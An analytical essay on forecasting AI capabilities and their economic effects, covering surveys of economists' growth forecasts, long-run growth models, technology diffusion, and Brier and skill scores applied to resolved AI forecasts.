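Commentators disagree about whether AI research will follow the same course as FrontierMath. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by 2026 one had produced a claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for models to make the same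 kind of progress in it. Naam accepts that machines can become superhuman at mathematics, because they can generate endless practice problems and check the answers without waiting for people or the physical world, but he doubts that this applies to most other work. An AI researcher may need weeks and a great deal of computing to learn whether an idea was good, which makes practice slow and expensive, though many smaller steps are easy to check.

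Forecasters can learn more by measuring how much help a system needs, as well as whether it succeeds alone. Naam describes a graph from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the company's research and development tasks, but completes none of them autonomously. A forecaster who recorded only autonomous completions would have nothing but zeros until the first one occurred. The share of tasks that AI leads can rise for years before then, which gives the forecaster a trend to extrapolate.

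## Going from capability to economic change

Someone who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do still has to predict how much it will change output, jobs and wages. Forecasters usually start from the current rate of economic growth. In the five years to 2025, the American economy grew by about 2.4 per cent a year. Most economists, including many who think AI will improve enormously, expect roughly the same rate for the next 25 years.

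### Large advances and ordinary growth

The best evidence of what economists expect comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey was unusually thorough, and respondents spent eight hours on it on average. However, only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, or 3 per cent, finished it. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the 69 "leading economists", but only two were from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names.

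Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, much like those the LEAP panel had used. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI had to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people, but respondents could assume that regulation or habit would delay its use.

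The table shows each group's average probability for moderate or rapid progress, and its median forecasts of annual growth.

| Group | Moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth 2025–2029 | The same, if progress is rapid | Growth 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
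| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists accounted for AI in their overall growth forecast. For 2025–2029, they expected growth of 2.0 per cent if AI progress was slow, 2.6 per cent if it was moderate and 3.3 per cent if it was rapid. Weighting these figures by the probabilities they gave the scenarios (39, 47 and 14 per cent) gives 2.5 per cent, which matches their overall forecast. They don't expect AI to add much growth, even if it progresses rapidly.

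The forecasts for 2025–2029 are weak evidence about AI's effects, because the AI in the scenarios need not exist until 2030. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are more informative, because businesses would have had about 15 years to use the AI by then. Even these could miss a boom between the two periods. If growth reached 8 per cent a year in the 2030s and then fell back to 3.5 per cent, the country would be far richer, but its growth in 2045–2049 would look ordinary. One respondent expected this pattern, with growth highest while AI was spreading and lower once most industries had adopted it.

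The 3.5 per cent growth forecast is below the 4.06 per cent that the American economy averaged from 1951 to 1973. The other forecasts for the rapid scenario also stay within the historical range, though some only just. By 2050, the economists expect 55 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62.6 per cent in January 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of the country's wealth, a share they last held in 1939. Unemployment rises only to 6 per cent in the forecast, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed.

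### What one percentage point adds up to

The difference between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent growth compounds into a large gap in output. Karger and colleagues calculate that American output would reach $43.7 trillion in 2050 under the economists' overall forecast and $54.7 trillion, or 25 per cent more, under their forecast for rapid progress. They assume that growth rises gradually to 3.5 per cent. If it were 3.5 per cent from the start, the gap would be about 27 per cent.

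| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 54 | 1.4 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.9 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 2.4 |
| 5.3% | 13 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 706 |

If the economy grew at the AI experts' 5.3 per cent a year for 25 years, it would end up almost twice as large as it would at 2.5 per cent. The last row shows what some economists call explosive growth, usually defined as at least 30 per cent a year. Every group's median was far below that.

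### The reasons respondents gave

The economists most often explained their growth forecasts by saying that new technologies take a long time to spread. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to cancel out some of the gains. A third group thought AI would run short of electricity, chips or data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

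Some economists forecast low growth in the rapid scenario because they thought AI might cause mass unemployment, unrest or even human extinction. A modest median can therefore reflect the views of both people who expect AI to change little and people who think it could destroy the economy. The economists' typical range for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress was 1 to 7 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance of a figure beyond either end.

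According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the respondents who forecast the most growth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh everything else. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still mean much in such a world, questioning, for example, whether it would include production in outer space.

### What the economists disagree about

People who argue about AI and growth may disagree about how good AI will get, or about what good AI will do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the main disagreement is about AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts:

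| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economic effects is about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI progress, and the split for 2045–2049 is similar. The study therefore appears to refute Cunningham.

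Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress accounts for a small share of the variance partly because the economists expected growth to differ by only about one percentage point between the scenarios. This part of the variance grows with the square of that difference. If respondents had expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, the same disagreement about its probability would have produced 100 times as much variance, nearly twice as much as the disagreement about growth within scenarios. Cunningham could still be right about a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, few of whom took part in the survey.

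The method also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so if one person expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, their disagreement counts as one about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may have imagined different AI under the same label, but they think this had little effect because respondents' written explanations were broadly consistent.

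### Anchoring or knowledge?

Respondents saw a graph of past growth beside the question. Karger and colleagues suggest that some may have "over-anchored to historical data", much as the number on a wheel of fortune influenced people's guesses about the United Nations. All four groups forecast growth of 2.4 or 2.5 per cent for 2025–2029. People with such different knowledge may have agreed so closely because they shared a starting point, or because 2.5 per cent is a sensible forecast for the next few years, as it usually has been.

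The economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent for 2045–2049 is harder to interpret because it can be compared with two baselines. Compared with the present rate of 2.4 per cent, it would suggest almost no change. But it is about a percentage point above the two official projections that the study cites for the late 2040s, 1.3 and 1.6 per cent, which are lower than the present rate mainly because the labour force will grow more slowly. That difference could well be the economists' estimate of AI's effect. One economist explicitly started from a rate without AI, about 2 per cent, and worked upwards.

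Their other answers suggest that they don't always stay close to the number they are shown. They expected the share of working hours in which people use generative AI to rise from about 3 per cent in 2024 to 10 per cent in 2030 and 40 per cent in 2050. They also forecast a much larger fall in labour force participation than the Congressional Budget Office does.

The economists' growth forecasts are about the right size for the amount of AI they expect people to use. Suppose people produce 30 per cent more per hour when they use AI. The economists expect AI to assist 24 per cent of working hours in 2030 if progress is rapid, compared with 10 per cent in their overall forecast. The extra 14 per cent of hours would add about 4 per cent to output over five years, or 0.8 points a year, which matches the difference between their growth forecasts of 3.3 per cent with rapid progress and 2.5 per cent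 overall. The 30 per cent is an assumption, however, and AI that outperforms every software engineer might add far more.

This is some evidence of knowledge, but it can't rule out anchoring, because every respondent saw the historical data. To test for this, researchers could randomise the thresholds they show, as with questions about AI scores. Half the economists would first consider whether growth in 2045–2049 will be above 3 per cent, and the other half whether it will be above 15 per cent. The two groups should give similar forecasts if they rely on knowledge, but the second group's should be higher if they are anchoring.

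A second test could hide the graph from half of the respondents. Economists who know the growth record should give much the same answers without it, while the public's answers might change because they would have less information. Replacing the graph with one that covers 10,000 years would be less useful. Forecasts might well rise, but a longer record is evidence, so respondents could be learning from it instead of anchoring on it.

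### The case for 2 per cent

Forecasts differ widely depending on which record they use. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects published scenarios. The lowest, based on Acemoglu's estimate, adds 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. The highest is growth of 30 per cent or more by the end of the decade, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considers possible.

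American output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for roughly 150 years, which makes it look like the safest record to extrapolate. In a 1995 article, the economist Charles Jones imagined someone in 1929 who fitted a straight line to the logarithm of output per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987. The forecast would have been only about 5 per cent off, despite the Depression and a world war.

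This record already includes the effects of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. Someone who forecasts 2 per cent growth is therefore assuming that people will keep making inventions of that size. To push growth well above the trend, AI would have to be more important than those inventions were, or add to growth while other inventions continued at their usual pace.

The main objection is that this steady growth depended on a large increase in research effort. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that American research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not increased. If each new idea takes more work to find than the last, growth will slow once the number of researchers stops rising. Growth could also speed up if AI takes over research and AI researchers can increase in number much faster than human ones. In either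 case, 2 per cent would no longer be a safe forecast.

A defender of the trend can reply that forecasters could use it without knowing why it was steady. Many must have had good reasons to expect a break at some point in those 150 years, and following those reasons would usually have made their forecasts worse. This is a strong argument for relying on the trend over the next five or ten years. It is weaker if AI replaces researchers, which no earlier technology in the record did.

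### Growth that speeds up

The rate of economic growth has changed greatly over human history. Robin Hanson roughly estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 280 times as fast in the first transition, to farming, and 60 times as fast in the second, to industry. If a third transition brought a similar change, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

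Hanson himself says the pattern only weakly suggests a new period of this kind. Two transitions are a tiny sample, and nobody measured output in the Stone Age. He answers people who find his forecast absurd by saying that a farmer in 1700 would have thought the same about an economy that doubles every 15 years.

Other economists describe the acceleration with a single equation, in which the economy's size x grows by an amount that depends on x itself:

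growth per year = c × xʳ

If r is 0, the economy gains the same amount every year. If r is 1, it grows by a constant percentage. If r is greater than 1, the percentage rises as the economy grows, which economists call hyperbolic growth. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an r of 2. If an economy with an r of 2 grows by 0.1 per cent a year today, it will double in 500 years, then in 250, then in 125, and the doubling times will never add up to more than 1,000 years. The formula therefore predicts infinite output 1,000 years from now. Output can't be infinite, so the equation must break down before then.

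Kremer's explanation is that a larger population has more ideas, and better ideas let the land feed a larger population. David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar model with random shocks to 12,000 years of estimated world output. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the model projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

The most serious objection is that growth stopped accelerating. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3 per cent a year recently, even though the economy is now several times as large. The ancient figures are also poor, and Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that we can't tell from them whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off jump, extending the curve makes little sense.

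People who expect acceleration say it paused because parents had fewer children as countries became rich, so extra output no longer produced more people to have ideas. AI could restore that loop, because a company can use its profits to buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them. Davidson examined this argument in a 2021 report on explosive growth, separate from his work on priors, and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible this century.

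Whether the loop would speed up growth depends on how much harder research becomes. Suppose each doubling of technology takes three times as much research as the last. If a doubling also lets the economy fund four times as much research, the next doubling takes three-quarters as long, and growth speeds up. If the economy can fund only twice as much, the next doubling takes 1.5 times as long, and growth slows. The long-run record doesn't show which case applies to AI, because people did all the research in the past.

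### How long a new technology takes to spread

The economists in the survey mostly had a different record in mind, that of general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity. These technologies can be used in many industries, keep improving, and lead to further inventions. They have been important but slow to raise productivity.

| Technology | First commercial use | Clear rise in productivity | Delay |
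|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's steam engine | 1776 | After 1850, in Britain | About 75 years |
| Electric power | 1882 | 1920s, in American factories | About 40 years |
| Microprocessor | 1971 | Late 1990s, in the United States | About 25 years |

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David explained why electricity was slow to bring economic gains. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners packed the machines around it on several floors. The first owners to switch to electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and built single-storey factories, with machines arranged in the order of the work. This required new buildings and managers who had learned to think differently, and few owners would tear down a working factory to make the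 change.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument that AI will follow this pattern. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish between new methods, products that use them, and the adoption of those products. AI companies may improve their methods every few months, but a hospital still has to test a product, train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect large effects to take decades. They call AI "normal" because they think it will spread like earlier technologies, many of which eventually had very large effects.

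This argument explains how benchmark scores could rise sharply while growth stayed at 2.5 per cent. It also fits the economists' forecasts. The information technology boom added about 0.65 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the late 1990s, and the economists expect rapid AI progress to add about one point to overall growth. So they may have assumed that AI would affect the economy much as computers did, but on a somewhat larger scale.

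Critics answer that AI should spread faster than electricity did. Businesses already have computers and internet connections, a new model can reach all its users the day it is released, and offices may not need to be redesigned to use AI that can follow ordinary instructions. The delays in the table also got shorter each time. Three cases can't establish a trend, but if generative AI took 15 to 25 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to raise productivity clearly, the rise would come between 2037 and 2047. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that downloading a product is the easy part of adopting it, and that people still have to change rules and habits.

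A more fundamental objection, which applies only to the rapid scenario, is that an electric motor made workers more productive but couldn't do their jobs, run the factory or invent the next motor. In a very simple model, the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI does some of them at almost no cost, and the people who used to do them move to the rest. If AI takes over a fifth of all work, all the workers can do the remaining four-fifths, and output rises by a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), while if AI takes over half, output doubles.

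The economists' extra 25 per cent by 2050 therefore corresponds to AI taking over about a fifth of work beyond what they already expect. That is plausible for AI that resembles a better computer. It seems low for AI that has outperformed every software engineer and paralegal since 2030, at no greater cost than a person, along with robots that can work in any factory. Law, politics and a preference for human service could keep the share that small. If displaced workers left the labour force, AI would have to take over more work to produce the same growth. But someone who forecasts 3.5 per cent for this scenario is assuming that these obstacles will hold for 20 years, despite the very large profits to be made by overcoming them. The history of electricity supports expecting a delay, but it is less clear that the delay would last that long when the machines can do the reorganising themselves.

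### Who has to prove what

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky treats the choice of record as a question about the burden of proof. He thinks the reaction "That's too wild" usually means that some simple way of looking at a claim makes it very unlikely. For example, someone who says their start-up will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the many others whose founders believed the same. For AI, the simple view is that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for 200 years, and that if AI were about to transform everything, American growth should already be rising.

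Karnofsky finds this objection reasonable, and it makes him more sceptical of forecasts that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. He answers that growth looks steady only over the past two centuries, and that it mostly accelerated before then. The economy has grown more in those 200 years than in all of earlier history, so the period that sceptics treat as normal is highly unusual. Steady growth also can't last indefinitely, because at 2 per cent a year output would multiply by about 10⁶⁹ in 8,000 years, close to the number of atoms in the galaxy.

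This shows that growth must change eventually, but a forecaster can accept that and still expect 2 per cent growth until 2050. It also doesn't show which way growth will change, since the same limit is compatible with a gradual slowdown. Karnofsky presents the long-run record as a reason to lower the burden of proof, not as a forecast, and he warns against relying too much on Roodman's projection.

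Karnofsky also considers the objection that experts have always said transformative AI was just around the corner. A review of past forecasts found that expectations peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after that. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Experts therefore seem to have had excessive hopes for human-level AI during only one long period, which is a weak reason to dismiss later forecasts. This review, Roodman's model and Davidson's report all came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, so they aren't independent support for his view.

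His argument succeeds against anyone who would reject explosive growth without looking at the evidence about AI, but it gives no reason to make explosive growth the default. Anyone who expects 30 per cent growth has to explain why a regularity that survived electricity and computers will end soon. Being nearly certain of 2 per cent even if machines replace researchers also needs a justification, because it assumes that the cause of that growth doesn't matter. The economists' range of 1 to 7 per cent for the rapid scenario allows for some doubt, but its upper end is less than a quarter of 30 per cent.

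### What recent figures can show

Productivity figures don't yet strongly support any of these views. Karger and colleagues report that total factor productivity grew by 0.97 per cent a year in the five years to 2025, about the rate that the superforecasters and the public expect to continue. They also cite Davis (2026), who found that employment in the industries most exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, one would expect wages to fall too.

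Narayanan and Kapoor would predict these figures, but so would most people who expect growth to accelerate later. AI assisted only about 3 per cent of working hours in 2024, so even a 30 per cent productivity gain in those hours would have raised total output by only about 1 per cent. An increase that small is hard to detect in national statistics, which vary by more than that from year to year. The figures are evidence against the claim that AI had already transformed the economy by 2025.

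Higher productivity growth in the next few years would be better evidence. A rise of half to one percentage point would match the computer boom and fit the view of AI as a normal technology. A rise of several points that lasted for years would exceed anything in the American record since 1870, and economists would have to take the older record of acceleration more seriously. But growth figures might give no warning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting growth of about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. A forecaster who shares that fear can't be reassured by ordinary growth and needs to measure AI's capabilities directly.

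## Combining estimates and scoring them against simple rules

Many short-term forecasts about AI have now come due, though forecasts of growth in the 2040s can't be checked yet. To judge the ones that have come due, we need a way to score their errors and a simple rule, such as no change, to compare the scores with. An expert whose errors are larger than the no-change rule's would have been more accurate by predicting that the value at the time of the forecast would stay the same.

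### The Brier score and the skill score

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

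A good average score requires both calibration and resolution, the two components that *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 per cent chance, about 30 per cent of them happen. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning has perfect calibration but no resolution.

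The skill score compares the forecaster's error with that of a simple rule:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ simple rule's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast only as accurate as the simple rule has a skill of 0, and a forecast less accurate than the rule has a negative skill.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts in the field 8.6 per cent. A simple rule that assumes no change would have given 0 per cent, because no AI had done it before.

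| Forecast | Probability | Squared error | Skill over no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.16 |

If AI had failed, both groups would have had errors below 0.01, but the no-change rule's error would have been zero. The skill score divides by that error, so it could not have been calculated. Skill relative to the no-change rule therefore only makes sense across several questions. A single surprise also can't show that a forecast of 2.3 per cent was unreasonable, because about one in 43 events given that probability should happen.

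How forecasts compare with a simple rule also depends on the rule chosen. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets had errors only 3 per cent smaller than a statistical model's for sports and 6 per cent smaller for film takings. But the sports model already used the teams' records. It beat a cruder model, which used only which team was at home, by 0.8 percentage points, and the market gained another 0.4. One could therefore describe the market's advantage as tiny, or as half the gain from knowing which teams are playing.

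### What 38 resolved questions showed

The olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise where experts and superforecasters also estimated the risk of human extinction. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that have resolved so far. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests: the olympiad, MATH (competition problems for high-school students), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

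| Probability given to the actual result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts. If we treat all four as yes-or-no questions to which a no-change forecast assigns 0 per cent, the average squared error is 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts. Both groups did badly but still beat the no-change forecast, which has an error of 1, so their skill relative to it is 0.18 and 0.42.

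Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake with green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high, and the experts' was 60 times as high. Anchoring on the present in every field would not have produced these errors, so it can't fully explain what the two groups got wrong about AI.

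Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than forecasts that assumed no change or simply extrapolated the trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

A rule that always predicts no change can beat a forecaster overall and still miss the events that matter. Suppose a tournament asks about 40 dramatic events, and two of them happen. The no-change rule gives each event 0 per cent, so its total squared error is 2. A forecaster gives 60 per cent to the two that happen and 25 per cent to the other 38. Her error is 2 × 0.16 + 38 × 0.0625, or about 2.7, which makes her skill relative to the rule −0.35. She rated the two events that happened as more likely than the rest,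 but the rule scores better because she gave too high a probability to the other 38.

A government that had to prepare for those two events would still have preferred her forecasts. The organisers could give consequential questions more weight to allow for this, as long as they set the weights before anyone knows the answers. Selecting the questions afterwards would be no fairer than counting them all equally, because someone who gives every dramatic event a 100 per cent chance would have a perfect score on the four AI questions.

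The tournament was also meant to show whose long-run forecasts deserve trust. So far it has not, because accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on the risks up to 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Contests on AI benchmarks

Forecasters already had a warning from an earlier contest. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind to predict the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2022. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports the results.

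| Test | Earlier best score | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Skill over no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% | 0.14 |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% | 0.54 |

The last column uses plain rather than squared errors because the forecasts are scores, not probabilities. The superforecasters thought any MATH score above 20 per cent was extremely unlikely, but they still beat the no-change forecast on both tests because they expected some improvement. Extrapolating the trend might not have helped with MATH, because its designers had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and expected that substantial progress would need new methods.

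Steinhardt's own forecasts for MATH were even lower. A year later he predicted the scores for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Two results are limited evidence, but they are consistent with his having learned from the first round without overreacting.

The prediction site Metaculus ran a larger tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. The site's combined forecasts showed no overall bias, but they were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. The last two are imperfect signs of AI progress. One computing measure tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the worst misses on computing came when the pandemic and cryptocurrency miners pushed up the price of chips.

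Metaculus scores numerical forecasts by how much more probability they put near the true value than a baseline forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely. Each extra point means twice as much probability near the true value. Forecasts averaged 0.7 points in the AI tournament, or about 1.6 times the baseline's probability, and 2.17 points, or 4.5 times, across all numerical questions on the site. The gap may be partly because many AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known.

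Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports how Metaculus compared with a simple rule, Laplace's rule of succession, on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. Alexander calls the gain on AI questions "about half as big", but it is about 70 per cent as big. AI looks somewhat harder to forecast than other subjects, unless Metaculus just asks harder questions about it.

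### A survey in which most people expected fast progress

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began asking readers what would happen in 2025. A review by Epoch AI gives the results for 421 forecasters. The last column is calculated from the others and again uses plain errors.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill over no change |
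|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
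| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

This record is much better than the superforecasters' in 2021, but some of the scores depend heavily on which reference level is used. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, and the organisers updated the reference levels several weeks later. Against the earlier SWE-bench level of 55 per cent, the same forecast and outcome give a skill of 0.73 instead of 0.23.

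The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median forecast made before o3, when the best score was 2 per cent, was about 30 per cent too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 per cent too high. Combining the two groups of forecasts produced a figure in between that happened to be almost exactly right.

The survey's baseline for the revenue forecast was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August. By December the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. A current baseline would have helped, but most of the error came from revenue growing nearly fivefold. Respondents could also give a range they thought was 80 per cent likely to contain the answer. Only 58 per cent of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 87 per cent of the ranges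 for SWE-bench.

Most respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A group like that will tend to forecast well in a year of rapid progress, so we can't infer that AI professionals in general would have done as well. Respondents who expected such machines later forecast the benchmark results slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

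### Questions that can only resolve early

Researchers' forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys seem to have become much less accurate. For the 2016 survey, Alexander counts six milestones that came sooner than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. Different researchers answered the same questions in 2022, and nine milestones came sooner than expected and none later.

The second count is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. Alexander was grading in 2023, and the earliest date on the 2022 list was 2024, for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, so the only errors he could find were milestones that arrived early. Three of the nine had also happened before the survey, which shows an outdated idea of the present more than bad forecasting. One of these was a poker program's victory over top professionals in 2019, which the researchers expected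 in 2027.

The milestones that ChatGPT reached are stronger evidence. It met five about three months after the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. The researchers also tended to put milestones the same number of years away whenever they were asked. Over the six years between surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later. Forecasting "about five years away" every year is a kind of no-change forecast that keeps the distance fixed instead of the level.

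LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, has also begun to produce results. The questions below have measurable answers, unlike the scenario question that titotal thought respondents had misread (*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*). *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review by a panel member, reports the results for the last two.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
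|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), 2026 | 14%, median expert | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours, median expert | 3 h 6 min in May |
| Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4%, most forecasters | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn, superforecasters | $100bn in July |

The programming result looks the most dramatic, but it comes from a test of only 15 problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert didn't expect a score of 33 per cent until 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached it, by solving five problems, shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems,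 so GPT-5.2 solved at most a few that were new to AI.

The experts' time-horizon forecast of 3.4 hours isn't wrong yet, though it may still prove too low. The reference level was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and METR published a figure twice as high before Forecasting Research Institute had finished collecting answers. Because a best result can never fall, a forecast for December could already be shown to be too low in October 2026, but not too high. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion, for example, may turn out to be too high. Early reports on such questions will nearly always make forecasters look too cautious, so a fair score has to wait for the closing date. The panel does better on questions without this asymmetry. Most members expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

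### Forecasts that were too bold

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, is the best-documented overshoot. AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. For example, the scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but *Checking in on AI-2027* reports best scores of 80 per cent in August and 82 per cent in late September.

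A no-change forecast predicts a pace of zero, so by the skill formula the scenario's pace has a skill of 1 − 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.46. That is respectable for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90 per cent. However, the authors graded their own forecast, and some grades depended on judgement. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of them explained that a low grade for how much AI speeds up research mostly reflected a revised view of how much it was helping to begin with, so the grade is weak evidence about the rate of progress. The scenario's revenue figures, by contrast, were too low.

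*2025 in AI predictions* lists other predictions that missed by more, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Aidan McLau's 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. McLau's squared error is 0.36. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed such a solution, which mathematicians have not yet formally validated. If it holds, McLau was less than a year too early, while the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 were decades too late, with a median forecast of about 2054. A Brier score for 2025 doesn't show this, because it gives a forecast the same penalty whether the event happens months later or never. Scoring the predicted date, or asking for probabilities for several dates, would show the difference.

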